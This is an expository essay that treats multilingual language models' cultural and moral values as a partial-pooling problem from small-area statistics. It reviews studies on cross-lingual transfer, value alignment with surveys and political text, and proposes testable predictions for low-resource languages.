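Suppose the text in the largest language averages 4 on the question of supporting a relative, and the text in the other two averages 8. In the joint fit, w is about 6.0 and the model's value for the smallest language is 6.2. With raw weighting, w drops to 4.4 and the smallest language's value to 4.7. The choice of procedure affects almost entirely the languages with the least data. The middle language's value only falls from 7.8 to 7.7, because nine-tenths of its estimate comes from its own text.

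A real network probably lies between these cases. As λ grows, nλ/(n + λ) approaches n. If λ were 10,000, the largest language would supply 90% of w even in the joint fit. A network with little room for language-specific departures should therefore have a target close to English, while one with more room might have a target closer to the average language. The algebra is a reason to expect a pull toward English in particular, but it is not enough to establish one.

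Developers can also change n by deciding how often to sample each language. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) used one training mixture that took only 5% of its text from English and 1.4% from each of the other languages they compared. This would weaken the pull toward English a good deal. But a language with little text can reach such a share only if its text is repeated, and a model learns less from each repetition. Longpre and colleagues observed these diminishing returns for Hindi and Swahili.

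### Shrinkage without a written penalty

In a language model, v is whatever the network does differently when the input is in Yoruba, not a separate set of parameters. The training objective has no λv² term, so something else must shrink v, most likely the fact that training stops.

When a parameter starts at w and is trained on a language whose data average ȳ, gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains networks, moves it toward ȳ at a speed proportional to the amount of data, n, and to the remaining distance. After training time t, it has covered 1 − e^(−nt) of the distance. The penalised formula with λ = 1/t gives nt/(1 + nt). The two fractions are 9.5% and 9.1% when nt is 0.1, and 63% and 50% when nt is 1. Stopping early therefore has almost the same effect as the penalty when a language has very little data, and a roughly similar effect when it has more.

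*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (2018) shows that gradient descent stopped at time t has an expected error at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, which adds a squared penalty, with penalty strength λ = 1/t. Grant, Finn and colleagues studied models that start from shared parameters and take a few steps on each new task in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (2018). They show that in linear regression, taking those steps is exactly equivalent to assuming a bell curve of likely parameter values centred on the starting point, with a width that depends on the number and size of the steps. For neural networks, they claim only an approximate equivalence.

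The picture fits post-training better than pretraining. A developer who fine-tunes a finished model on a small set of Yoruba answers starts from shared parameters and changes them only slightly. In pretraining, English sentences are mixed in with the Yoruba ones and keep changing the same parameters, so there is no fixed starting point to stay close to.

In pretraining, a model's skill in a language depends heavily on text in other languages, some of which contribute more than others. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters to find a formula for the loss in each language, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Their best formula adds up three sources of data for a language: its own text, discounted for repetition; text from three other languages, each with its own weight; and everything else, with one common weight. A version that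 counted only a language's own text explained 70% of the variation in loss among multilingual models, and adding the other languages raised this to 98%. For mixtures of languages not used to fit the formula, giving the three other languages their own weights raised the figure from 66% to 82%.

### Languages with no post-training data

For a language absent from the post-training data, n is zero, so γ is zero and the model's value is w. In survey terms, this is a purely synthetic estimate, like the vaccination figure for a Nigerian local government area that no interviewer visited. Apertus has more than 1,600 such languages, and everything it learned in post-training about refusing, advising and hedging in them came from other languages.

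Even when Bemba has zero weight in post-training, pretraining text in the language may still affect what the model says in Bemba about marriage or church. But where post-training overrides pretraining, as developers intend with refusals, Bemba speakers had no part in setting the norm.

Synthetic estimates can be good. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) wrote matched school maths problems in 15 languages and modelled how well different language models solved them. Their predictors were each model's size, whether it reasoned step by step before answering, how much web text each language has and how far its grammar is from English. They then left out one language at a time and predicted every model's score in it. The predictions were off by about 6.0 percentage points, an error 39% smaller than that of a simple average. Adding results from just ten problem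 templates in the missing language reduced the error to about 4.2 points. This is small-area estimation applied to languages, although here the researchers' statistical model does the borrowing, and it estimates language models' scores.

The predictions failed mostly where a model had a specific weakness. Features of the languages explained 92% of the variation between languages, but only 23% of the variation in how individual models performed in individual languages. One version of Apertus scored 23% in English, compared with the 75% predicted from its size and the language.

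School maths is also the favourable case, and Enevoldsen and colleagues chose it for that reason. The right answer to a sum is the same in Marathi and English, whereas the right answer to a medical question may vary with local practice. When γ is zero, the error in a value equals the community's distance from w. That distance is zero for a sum, but nobody knows what it is for the uncle who paid the school fees, and a developer with no post-training data in the language has few ways to find out.

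### Where the analogy fails

James and Stein's formula sets the amount of shrinkage from the spread of the data, and small-area models estimate A. A network does neither, and its effective λ results from the learning rate, the number of steps, the size of the model and other settings that developers choose for overall performance. But the best λ differs by question. The percentage of the human body that is water is the same everywhere, so A is zero and complete pooling is right. Emergency telephone numbers vary by country, so A is large, and a model that gives 911 as the emergency number when asked in Greek has pooled too much.

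Both examples come from *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025), which tested what happens when developers deliberately bring languages closer together inside a model. The researchers applied four methods of doing this to a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and tested it in Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. One test had academic questions with the same answers everywhere. The other asked about everyday local customs, with the country's name removed so that only the language indicated which country was meant. On average, all four methods raised the academic scores, by 0.3 to 2.3 points, and lowered the scores on local customs, by up to 3.4 points.

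These changes are small and come from one model, but they are in the direction we would expect if a single λ governed both kinds of question. Han and colleagues also found that the two kinds of knowledge respond best to intervention at different depths of the network, so λ may differ somewhat between them, and a model might in principle pool facts more than customs. Knowing a custom is also different from endorsing it, so even this experiment does not test values.

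Limited capacity is a second difficulty. In the James-Stein setting, the total error stays below that of the direct estimates however unlike the groups are. But a network has a fixed number of parameters, and every added language uses some of them. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues found it to be mild. By their formula, serving four times as many languages without lowering quality in any of them requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total. That is 32% less text per language, so sharing still saves data.

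Languages can also interfere with one another. In partial pooling, one group harms another only by pulling it toward a wrong value, but two languages in a network may compete for the same parameters even if the right answer is identical in both. Longpre and colleagues compared models trained half on one language and half on another with models trained on a single language. Their score is zero if the second language neither helped nor hurt, and negative if it slowed learning. The average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that do not. Urdu and Pashto had clearly negative scores with every other language. The researchers measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest, but the estimates matched the measurements fairly well.

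Script probably matters because of the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. Spanish and Portuguese share many tokens, so training on one directly changes how the model processes the other. Russian and Polish are also related, but they share far fewer tokens because they use different alphabets. A tokenizer may also keep an English word whole but split a Telugu word into several pieces, so the same number of tokens contains less Telugu text. Surveys have no equivalent problem, since a respondent in a remote district still counts as one respondent.

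Finally, much of a language's corpus may be translated from another language. More than four-fifths of the Yoruba corpus described earlier is machine-translated English. A statistician who treated it as local data would overestimate γ, because the ȳ for Yoruba already includes a good deal of English.

### Which languages lend

So far every language has borrowed from one common value. Feldman and colleagues instead penalise the difference between every pair of groups' estimates, multiplied by a measure of how similar the two groups are, so some pairs have closer ties than others. Each estimate then becomes a weighted average of all the groups' direct estimates. A group can borrow from another even without a direct tie, if a third group connects them.

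The weights are never negative and add up to one, so a pooled estimate always lies within the range of the direct estimates. Pooling therefore could not explain a model expressing more individualistic views in Yoruba than its training text supports in any language.

In Feldman and colleagues' method, a statistician can supply the similarities used for pooling, perhaps with an expert's help. A shared network learns similarities between languages during training, and researchers have to find out what they are. Most of the evidence is about models' abilities rather than their values.

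Uppadhyay, Kodali and colleagues (2026), in *DEPART*, ran seven open models on 15 tests in up to 63 languages. They analysed the results with a hierarchical model, which is itself a form of partial pooling:

score = overall average + test effect + language effect + model effect + noise

The variance of the language effects corresponds to A. A typical language was 7.8 points from the average on tests of understanding and 8.8 on tests of reasoning. Uppadhyay and colleagues then added each language's script, family, resource class, and distance from English in grammar, sound and geography, much as the Fay-Herriot model adds covariates. The typical deviations shrank to 3.5 points for understanding and 2.1 for reasoning. These features explained 79% of the variance between languages in understanding and 92% in reasoning, though with wide margins (57% to 93%, and 73% to 99%).

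These percentages don't draw on the models' internal activations. In a fuller analysis, Uppadhyay and colleagues added a measure of how similar a model's activations were for the same sentences in English and in another language. This similarity was the strongest single predictor. Models scored 6.5 points higher on understanding and 9.4 points higher on reasoning in languages whose activations were one standard deviation closer to those for English. The number of tokens per word had no clear effect on average, but its effect on reasoning scores varied by about six points either way from model to model, so tokenizers matter in some models and hardly at all in others.

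The result is a correlation, as Uppadhyay and colleagues note. Languages may do well because they borrow from English, but a language with plenty of clean text might also end up close to English inside the model and do well on tests without the closeness causing the high scores. If the borrowing is real, it would help on a reasoning test, because the right answers are the same in English and Yoruba. But on a question of family duty, it would pull the model's Yoruba answers toward English norms, whether or not Yoruba speakers share them.

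English isn't always the best lender, even for ability. In the pairwise scores of Longpre and colleagues, it was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 targets, ahead of French with 16 and Spanish with 13. Their measure was loss in pretraining. Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026), in *GRPO Beyond English*, looked at a later stage, reinforcement learning on maths and logic puzzles, where a program checks each answer and training rewards the correct ones. They trained nine models in each of 11 languages separately and tested them in all of them. Some of the average gains, in percentage points on the types of puzzle used in training, were:

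| Training language | Gain in French | Gain in Telugu | Gain in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 21.8 | 18.9 | 17.3 |
| Spanish | 24.6 | 20.4 | 18.6 |
| French | 25.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Telugu | 20.8 | 31.2 | 20.5 |
| Swahili | 19.3 | 18.7 | 32.2 |

Training on Spanish puzzles improved performance on French ones nearly as much as training on French did. For Swahili, English was the worst of the ten other training languages, and Telugu, which is unrelated to Swahili and has a different script, was the best. English may have ranked last because the models had already learned most of what they could from it in pretraining. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the training language, because in these runs training also rewarded the models for reasoning in English, whatever the language of the puzzle.

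The Swahili results matter more for the pooling argument than the ranking of source languages does. Training in Swahili raised the Swahili score by 32.2 points, nearly 12 more than training in the best substitute language. For French, the difference was one point. Data from other languages could almost completely replace French data, which has close relatives with plenty of data, but worked much less well for Swahili, which doesn't. Dobler and colleagues also found that when they trained certain Qwen models on Swahili or Telugu, performance in other languages collapsed on puzzles with English content. They ran each setting only once, so individual figures may be partly luck.

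### Grammar or culture

A low-resource language may borrow values its speakers don't hold if grammar and script determine which languages it borrows from. There is some evidence from inside the network that they do. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds that two languages share more of a model's machinery for handling syntax when their grammars are more alike. This is hardly surprising for syntax, so testing whether the same pattern holds for moral questions would be more informative.

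Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, come closest to running one. They adapted English stories about hard decisions into Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish, replacing local details such as company names. Each story comes with a character with stated priorities, and the model judges whether an action is acceptable from that character's point of view. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model in one language at a time and tested it in all six, including English. Training in either Korean or Hindi, which both put the verb at the end of the sentence, raised the score in the other by 2.1 points. Training in Chinese, which shares a Confucian heritage with Korean, raised the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training in Korean lowered the Chinese score by 0.4. Lee and colleagues conclude that linguistic similarity drives transfer in moral reasoning and cultural similarity does not.

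That is a large conclusion to draw from one small model, gaps of a point or two, and a single pair of languages representing cultural closeness. The test also measures ability, since a model does well by working out what a described character would think, whatever the model itself would endorse. The conclusion is still worth taking seriously because one might have expected culture to matter in this task, and the weak transfer between Korean and Chinese is the opposite of what a cultural explanation predicts.

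Hate-speech detection is another task that depends on norms, since communities disagree about what is hateful. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) finds that linguistic similarity is the best measurable predictor of how well a detector trained in one language works in another, but the correlation is 0.46, which leaves most of the variation unexplained. Some of the languages that helped each other seemed to share culture, but the study could not fully separate the effect of culture from the effects of the posts' topics and the people who labelled them.

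These ties may come from training and not carry over to everything a finished model does. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) prompted models with worked examples in one language and tested them in another, without changing any parameters. For most combinations of model and task, linguistic similarity did not predict which language's examples helped.

Suppose a low-resource language does borrow values mainly from languages with similar grammar. Imagine asking speakers to rate how acceptable it is to serve beef to guests, from 0 to 10, and that Korean and Chinese speakers both average 9 while Hindi speakers average 2. These figures are invented, but their direction is probably right. Suppose also that Korean had very little text, so that γ was 0.2. If Korean borrowed by grammar, with 80% of its target from Hindi and 20% from Chinese, the target would be 3.4 and the model's value in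 Korean would be 4.5. If it borrowed by culture, with those shares reversed, the target would be 7.6 and the model's value would be 7.9. In the first case, the model would advise Korean hosts against serving beef, even though it is an ordinary dinner for their guests.

More Korean text would help, but more Hindi text would only make the model learn the wrong values more precisely. Borrowing by grammar would do no harm on a question where Hindi and Korean speakers agree, perhaps respect for grandparents, so a test restricted to such questions would miss the problem. Korean in fact has plenty of text, so the danger is to small languages whose relatives with the most text belong to a different society. Belarusian's large relative, Russian, is also spoken next door, so borrowing by grammar and borrowing by geography would both draw on Russian.

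### Five predictions

If shared networks pool values in roughly this way, five things should follow that researchers can check. Each could turn out false.

1. **A model's values should differ less between languages than people's values do.** Pooled estimates have a variance of γA, where the true values have a variance of A. A researcher can put the same survey questions to a model in many languages and to people in the matching countries, and compare the spread. Equal or greater spread in the model would count against pooling, once repeated sampling has removed the noise in its answers. A narrow spread is only weak support, because a developer who trained one set of norms into every language on purpose would get the same result.

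2. **The pull should be stronger where data are scarcer.** The share of a community's distance from the shared value that survives in the model is γ, or n/(n + λ). With λ = 10, a language with 1,000 items keeps 99% of its difference, one with 100 keeps 91%, and one with a single item keeps 9%. To test this fairly, a researcher has to compare communities that are about equally far from the shared value. Otherwise a sparse language whose speakers happen to agree with everyone else will look well served.

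3. **The pull should be toward data-rich languages and not toward the average language.** This depends on how much room the network has for local departures, so it is less certain than the second prediction. The useful questions are those on which English speakers are themselves unusual. If answers in sparse languages end up near the world average on such questions, the joint penalised fit describes the network better than raw weighting does.

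4. **The largest errors should be for atypical communities.** The average error is (1 − γ) times a community's distance from the target, so scarcity alone doesn't decide it. A language with γ = 0.2 whose speakers are one point from the target has an error of 0.8. A better-supplied one with γ = 0.5 and speakers three points away has an error of 1.5. If errors followed the amount of data and had nothing to do with how unusual a community is, something other than pooling would be causing them, such as plain failure to understand the language.

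5. **Values should vary little where pooling is strong.** The sampling noise in a pooled estimate is γ²D. In the survey example this is zero with no respondents, 0.16 with two, 0.25 with eight and 0.08 with eighty. It peaks where n equals λ and is lowest at the two extremes, so a language with almost no data should have a stable value, borrowed nearly whole. This is the prediction that is hardest to test. The formula describes how much a value would change if developers retrained the model on a different sample of text, which is expensive to try. Experimenters usually ask one finished model the same question several times, or in several wordings. If the answers in a sparse language are erratic, either the network pools less than the theory assumes or it has trouble reading and writing the language, and repeated questions alone will not distinguish the two.

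## Whether expressed values move toward dominant languages

Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a model how strongly a nephew should keep supporting the uncle who paid for his schooling, and the answers average 4 out of 10 in English and 6 in Yoruba. The 6 could be a local value, learned from what Yoruba speakers write, or a borrowed one, learned from text in other languages. A borrowed value can still differ from the English one, because the model may have borrowed it from French or from an average of many languages. The 6 could also be noise, and another translation of the same question might have produced a 3. A difference between languages is consistent with all three explanations.

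Published experiments allow a rough check on the first four of the five predictions. None of the researchers set out to test partial pooling, so some comparisons are awkward.

### Spread between languages

If models pool values, their answers should differ less between languages than people's answers do. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) comes closest to measuring this. Wu and Piper took the plot summary of one novel from each of 14 countries, machine-translated every summary into the 14 countries' main languages, and paid three people per story in each language to write its moral. Seven models then wrote morals for the same summaries, instructed to answer as a native speaker from the relevant country. Wu and Piper scored pairs of morals for similarity in meaning, where 1 means identical.

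Morals that people wrote for the same story in different languages had an average similarity of about 0.42. Nearly all the models wrote morals that were significantly more similar across languages. For one story, GPT-4o's morals invoked justice in 12 of the 14 languages. Two small models varied more than people did, but their morals matched the human ones poorly, and Wu and Piper attribute the extra variation to poor quality. Judged by variation alone, those two models would have seemed the most culturally sensitive.

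The comparison behind this apparent shrinkage mixes differences between languages with differences between people, because two human morals in different languages also come from two different people. Morals from people who share a language were only 0.011 more similar than morals from people with different languages, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. So nearly all the human spread is individual disagreement, and A, the variance between communities, is tiny on this task. A single model will look uniform next to many different people even if it has captured every cultural difference. A fair test would collect several morals from the model in each language and measure how much more they differ between languages than within one, which isn't possible with only one moral per passage.

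Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) provide a second comparison in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, from the project that produced the Community Alignment dataset. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India about everyday requests to a chatbot, such as help talking to one's mother. For each request, people picked their favorite from a set of contrasting answers. Most of the sets varied along one of two scales derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, authority, family) to secular-rational values, and the other from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression.

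The researchers gave 21 models the same requests, and a judge model placed each answer on the two scales. In English, nearly all the answers were secular and self-expressive, but only 41% of the human preferences were. French, Italian and Portuguese answers leaned the same way but varied more. In Hindi, some models' answers shifted toward traditional and survival values.

The survey results don't support calling the Hindi shift a local value, because people's preferences varied a great deal within each country but were distributed much the same way in all five. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the requests were too mundane to divide countries. Survey questions about God or abortion separate Indians from Americans more sharply than requests for travel tips do. On these requests, some models differed more between English and Hindi than people differed between the United States and India, which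 is the opposite of what pooling predicts.

The main analysis leaves out some choices that complicate this result. People could also choose a default answer from Llama-3.3-70B, which usually leaned toward self-expression. Americans did so 61% of the time and Indians only 35%. Poor Hindi from the model can't explain the gap, since half the Indian participants read the answers in English and the rest read professional translations. Indians may like the usual chatbot's values less than Americans do, or they may just dislike its style.

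In one example of the shift, the small model Llama 3.1 8B was asked to introduce a paper on the importance of Wikipedia. In English, it wrote about civic engagement and inclusivity. In Hindi, it listed practical benefits, such as that Wikipedia is free and saves time. A judge could well score the Hindi text lower on self-expression, but at least part of the difference may arise because the model can produce a narrower range of content in Hindi.

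### Political text in sixteen languages

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of how language affects political content. It covers 11 models from nine developers, 16 languages and 14 topics, including immigration, gender and public transport. For every combination, the model wrote ten passages arguing for a position, ten arguing against it and ten following a neutral brief. A simple classifier learned to tell the "for" passages from the "against" passages, then placed the neutral ones on the line between them. The average position of the neutral passages, called the neutral point, shows where a model's supposedly balanced text falls between the "for" and "against" passages it wrote in the same language.

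The researchers then split the variation among roughly 25,000 neutral passages by source:

| Source of variation | Share of all variation | Share of the systematic part |
|---|---|---|
| Language, alone or combined with topic | 7.4% | 62% |
| Topic alone | 3.1% | 26% |
| Anything involving the choice of model | 1.4% | 12% |
| Differences between the ten passages of one combination | 88.0% | not included |

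Only 12% of the variation is systematic, and within that 12%, language matters about five times as much as the choice of model. The other 88% comes mostly from wording, since each of the ten passages had a slightly different prompt. That share hardly changed when Amayuelas and colleagues removed the randomness from word selection in five of the models. The averages are still dependable, because language-by-topic patterns from two halves of the data correlate at 0.87.

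No language leans the same way on every topic. Japanese text was the least favourable to democracy and Arabic text the most, but on AI regulation Japanese was the most favourable and Arabic was slightly below average. This pattern is similar across the eleven models. The average of any ten predicts the eleventh with a correlation of about 0.61, or about 0.9 after correcting for sampling noise.

Such a pattern is evidence against the simplest form of shrinkage, in which γ is zero everywhere and the model expresses one set of values in every language. The neutral point would then be the same in Thai as in French, apart from noise, and switching language would affect the expressed values no more than switching to a synonym.

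The results also count against the view that models adopt the values of a language's speakers, since the neutral points should then follow public opinion. Amayuelas and colleagues compared the two on the 11 topics for which the World Values Survey has suitable questions, and found no significant correlations after correcting for the 11 tests. The languages also did not group by civilisation. The closest pairs were Spanish with Russian, German with Portuguese, Hindi with Swahili, and Greek with Chinese.

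Partial pooling also has trouble explaining the lack of correlation with the survey. If γ were the same everywhere, shrinkage would reduce the differences between communities without changing their direction, so the model's answers should still correlate with the survey. Borrowing between languages with similar grammar could break the correlation, as in the invented example of Korean and Hindi views on beef. But Greek and Chinese don't have similar grammar, and neither do Hindi and Swahili.

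The missing correlation is only weak evidence against agreement with local opinion. With 16 languages, a rank correlation on a single topic has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so moderate agreement could easily have gone unnoticed. The human benchmark is also imprecise, because the survey figure for a language averages over the countries where people speak it. Finally, a neutral point isn't quite an opinion. If a model argued against immigration more fiercely in Thai than in French, its neutral Thai passages would seem to lean in favour of immigration even if their content matched the French ones. There is no reason to expect a survey of Thai speakers to show that shift.

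Translation could also explain the pattern the models share. All 11 received the same prompts, which a single model had translated from English once, so a misleading phrase would push every model the same way. To roughly bound this effect, the researchers swapped synonyms for the word that sets the stance, such as "regarding" for "about". A swap moved the neutral point by 0.163 units, while a change of language moved it by 0.284 and a change of model by 0.085. A different translation would therefore have to matter much more than a synonym to account for the whole language effect. That seems unlikely for Spanish but more plausible for Swahili, where an audit flagged the most phrases.

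The most plausible reading is that models have stable habits in each language that don't come from its speakers' opinions. These habits might come from the kind of text available online in that language. For example, if most Thai documents about democracy are government notices, a model could learn to write about democracy in a way that few Thai people would recognise as their view. In terms of small-area estimation, the direct estimate would be biased, and more Thai text of the same kind wouldn't correct the bias.

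### Moral judgments

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined which considerations influence a model's moral verdicts. They gave 13 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, moral scenarios in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They used a dictionary to score the words of each scenario for five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. From about 265,000 verdicts on translated scenarios, they worked out which concerns made the models more likely to call an action permissible.

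English, Russian and Chinese had the same profile. Words about care and fairness made approval more likely, and words about loyalty, authority and sanctity made it less likely. The three societies have rather different moral traditions, so the shared profile looks borrowed, or at least common to the model. The other languages had different profiles. Loyalty had a strong positive effect in Hindi, authority had a positive effect in Spanish and Arabic, and fairness had a negative effect in Spanish.

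The amount of data doesn't explain this grouping. If scarcity strengthened the pull toward English, Hindi would have been closer to the English profile than Chinese was. Spanish has more data than most languages, so its differences from English could reflect Spanish speakers' own values, but it would be surprising if they treated an action's fairness as a reason against it.

To compare the models with the communities themselves, Farid and colleagues used a separate dataset that speakers of each language produced natively. It contains people's verdicts on dilemmas and their answers to a questionnaire about moral concerns. The researchers tested whether those concerns predicted the models' choices. Care, supposedly the most universal concern, did not predict them in any of the six languages, and no concern did in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi. The researchers still describe the match with human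 values as partial, because the weight the models give loyalty in Hindi resembles what psychologists have reported about South Asia.

The native dataset also shows how often the models agreed with the majority of speakers, on a scale from 0 to 1 called F1:

| Language | Agreement with native speakers (F1) |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
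| Hindi | 0.32 |

The Hindi score of 0.32 is so low that it looks more like failure at the task than like a borrowed value, even though pooling would predict that English scores highest and that the worst errors occur where the model has less data. If a dilemma has two possible verdicts and they are equally common, a model that always gives the same verdict scores about 0.33, and one that guesses at random scores about 0.5. A model that applied American morality to every Hindi dilemma should beat both, because Americans and Hindi speakers presumably agree about most of them.

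Farid and colleagues also traced phrases in one model's answers back to its training data. About 89% of the web documents that matched its Chinese answers were in Chinese, and 85% of those that matched its Spanish answers were in Spanish. These matches are weak evidence that the model draws its moral judgments from local sources, because a search for the exact wording of a Spanish answer will find little besides Spanish text. In addition, only about 3% of the words in the English answers matched anything, and the share was similarly low in other languages.

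A model can show the same moral profile in two languages and still reach different verdicts in them. In one example from *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026), rich parents refuse to help their son's pregnant girlfriend until she takes a paternity test. A model condemned the parents in English and sided with them in Chinese. To find out why such verdicts change, the researchers separately varied the language of the dilemma and the language in which the model had to write its reasoning. They tested nine models on 847 dilemmas from an English-language Reddit forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese collection.

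Switching the language of the reasoning changed the share of "in the wrong" verdicts by about 7 percentage points on average, compared with about 3.5 for switching the language of the dilemma. Some models ignored the instruction to reason in English. Among those that mostly followed it, the ratio of the two effects on the Chinese dilemmas fell from about 2 to 1.6. The order in which models ranked moral concerns barely changed between conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88, but most models were more lenient when they read and reasoned in Chinese.

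The human labels suggest that the models' more lenient verdicts in Chinese do not reflect a more forgiving Chinese morality. In the Chinese collection, people blamed the narrator in roughly half of the dilemmas (an estimate converted from multiple-choice labels) and models did so in about 30%, so extra leniency takes most models further from the Chinese annotators. Li and colleagues point out that the models' reasoning was about four times shorter in Chinese and that lenient verdicts tend to go with short reasoning. If shorter reasoning causes the leniency, the difference between the languages has nothing to do with values.

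### Matching the question to the country

A model with local values should match a country's survey results more closely when the question is in that country's language. Two studies tested this with the World Values Survey and got different results.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, put 101 of the survey's questions to four models in seven languages. They started from each model's answer in English and measured its distance from the answers of people in the matching country or language group, on a scale from 0 to 1. The starting distances were between 0.31 and 0.37. Then they changed the prompt and recorded how much closer the model came:

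| Model | Question in the local language | Forecast of a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | +0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | +0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.012 | +0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | +0.034 |

Using the local language alone barely improved the models' agreement with its speakers, and it somewhat reduced Qwen's. It still moved the answers by 0.105 to 0.137 on the same scale, but the answers in Arabic or Hindi did not move toward those of the people who speak these languages.

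The forecasts show that the models contain more information about local opinion than their own answers reflect. When GPT-5.4 was asked how someone from Jordan would answer, its forecasts came much closer to the Jordanian survey than its own answers did, especially on religion. Even so, forecasting closed only about a fifth of the gap for the two best models. Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three smaller models specialised for Arabic, Russian or Hindi. None forecast opinion in its own region as well as GPT-5.4 or Gemini did, but the comparison was hardly fair because the specialised models had only about 8 billion parameters.

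By contrast, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) reports that matching the prompt's language to the country improved agreement with that country's opinions in over 82% of 240 comparisons, across eight models, ten countries and three prompt styles. When the language was the only hint about the country, average agreement rose from 0.812 to 0.837 for China and from 0.841 to 0.861 for Germany, where 1 is a perfect match.

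The two results probably conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues asked each model what percentage of people would choose each option, whereas Wedgwood and colleagues asked for a single answer. Stating percentages is close to forecasting a population's answers, the task that models in the other study did best. Two of the three prompt styles also told the model which country to imitate. The eight languages, which include German, Japanese and Spanish but not Arabic or Hindi, are all fairly well resourced.

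A model can infer something about who might be asking from the language of a question, and it can use this to describe opinions. It seems to use it much less when giving its own answer. The man in Ibadan wants advice rather than a prediction of what a typical Nigerian would say, so the first column of the table is closer to his situation.

### Which values the models share

Liu and colleagues also compared the models' English answers with survey results from 66 countries, which helps show which countries' values the shared ones resemble. The answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, agreed most with those from the United States (0.897) and Chile (0.895) and least with those from Egypt (0.786) and Myanmar (0.788). They were not especially close to China's, and their overall pattern resembled GPT-4's.

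To test whether such a model just reflects the average person, the researchers measured how well the average of all countries' answers agreed with each country's, and used that as a baseline. DeepSeek-R1 matched the United States about as well as the average did, and it matched some other rich countries better. It did worse than the average for most countries, including Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. This proves little, since an average is close to most of its members by construction and any error in a model would make it do worse. The tilt toward rich countries is more informative, and it fits the third prediction, that the pull is toward data-rich languages and not toward the average one.

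These questions were in English, though, so the answers show which values the model expresses in the language with the most training data, but not how far its answers in other languages move toward those values.

The country results also support the fourth prediction, that errors are largest for atypical communities. In the survey, Egypt, Libya and Jordan resemble one another but few of the countries that DeepSeek-R1 matches well, and Myanmar resembles almost no other country. DeepSeek-R1's answers matched Mongolia's surprisingly well and Egypt's poorly, even though Arabic has far more text than Mongolian. How unusual a country's opinions are therefore seems to matter more here than how much text exists in its language. Of the first four predictions, this one supports the pooling account most clearly, though the same reservation about English questions applies.

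### Languages with little data

The second prediction, that scarcity strengthens the pull, matters most for low-resource languages and has the least evidence. Swahili is the only language in these survey comparisons from Joshi and colleagues' class 2 or below, and it appears as one of 16 points in Amayuelas and colleagues' correlations. Wedgwood and colleagues include Kenya but question the models in English. Hindi is the only South Asian language in the comparisons, and none of them covers Yoruba or any Indigenous language of the Americas or Australia.

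The World Values Survey translates its questionnaire into languages that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language, so it has no questionnaire in most small languages and no separate record of their speakers' views.

The neutral points that Amayuelas and colleagues publish for every language and topic do allow one rough check. Averaging the gaps over the 14 topics gives these distances:

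| Language | Average distance from English | Average distance from the mean of all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| German | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| French | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| Hindi | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Japanese | 0.48 | 0.29 |

Ten languages are closer to English than Swahili is. If scarcity pulled languages toward English, Swahili should be the closest, or nearly so. A strong pull toward English ought to be visible, because English is further from the mean than any language except Japanese. Swahili isn't unusually close to the mean either.

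This evidence covers only one language and measures values indirectly. Translation errors were also most common in Swahili, and random errors make results differ more, much as sampling noise spreads out direct estimates. The models' true Swahili values could be nearly the same as their English ones, with bad phrasing causing the apparent difference. The figures can't rule that out, but they don't support the prediction.

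### How to tell the three apart

The possible causes of a difference between languages would leave different traces:

| | When the question is reworded or retranslated | Next to a survey of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Local value | The answer holds | Close, even where the speakers are unusual |
| Borrowed value | The answer holds | Off where the speakers differ from the lender |
| Noise | The answer moves about | No steady relation |

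By this standard, the Hindi verdicts in the native moral dilemmas look like noise. The political text is harder to classify because the averages are stable but don't match any survey. Classifying it would require a second, independent translation.

A better experiment would start with prompts from native speakers. A Yoruba speaker writing about the uncle would probably make clear whether he is older or younger than the parent, which English leaves out and which may change what the nephew owes him. A prompt translated from English would lack such details. But a question that exists only in Yoruba has no English counterpart to compare it with, so half the questions would be written in each language, and two people would translate each one into the other. Li and colleagues did something like this with their Reddit and Chinese dilemmas, using machine translation. If the model answers questions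 first written in Yoruba differently from equivalent ones translated into it, the prompts are causing the difference.

The same questions should also go to three groups of people: Yoruba speakers in Nigeria, Nigerians who answer in English, and Americans. Comparing the two Nigerian groups helps separate the effect of language from the effect of country. The questions need to be ones the groups disagree on.

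A few factual questions about each dilemma, such as who paid the school fees, would catch cases where the model didn't understand the text.

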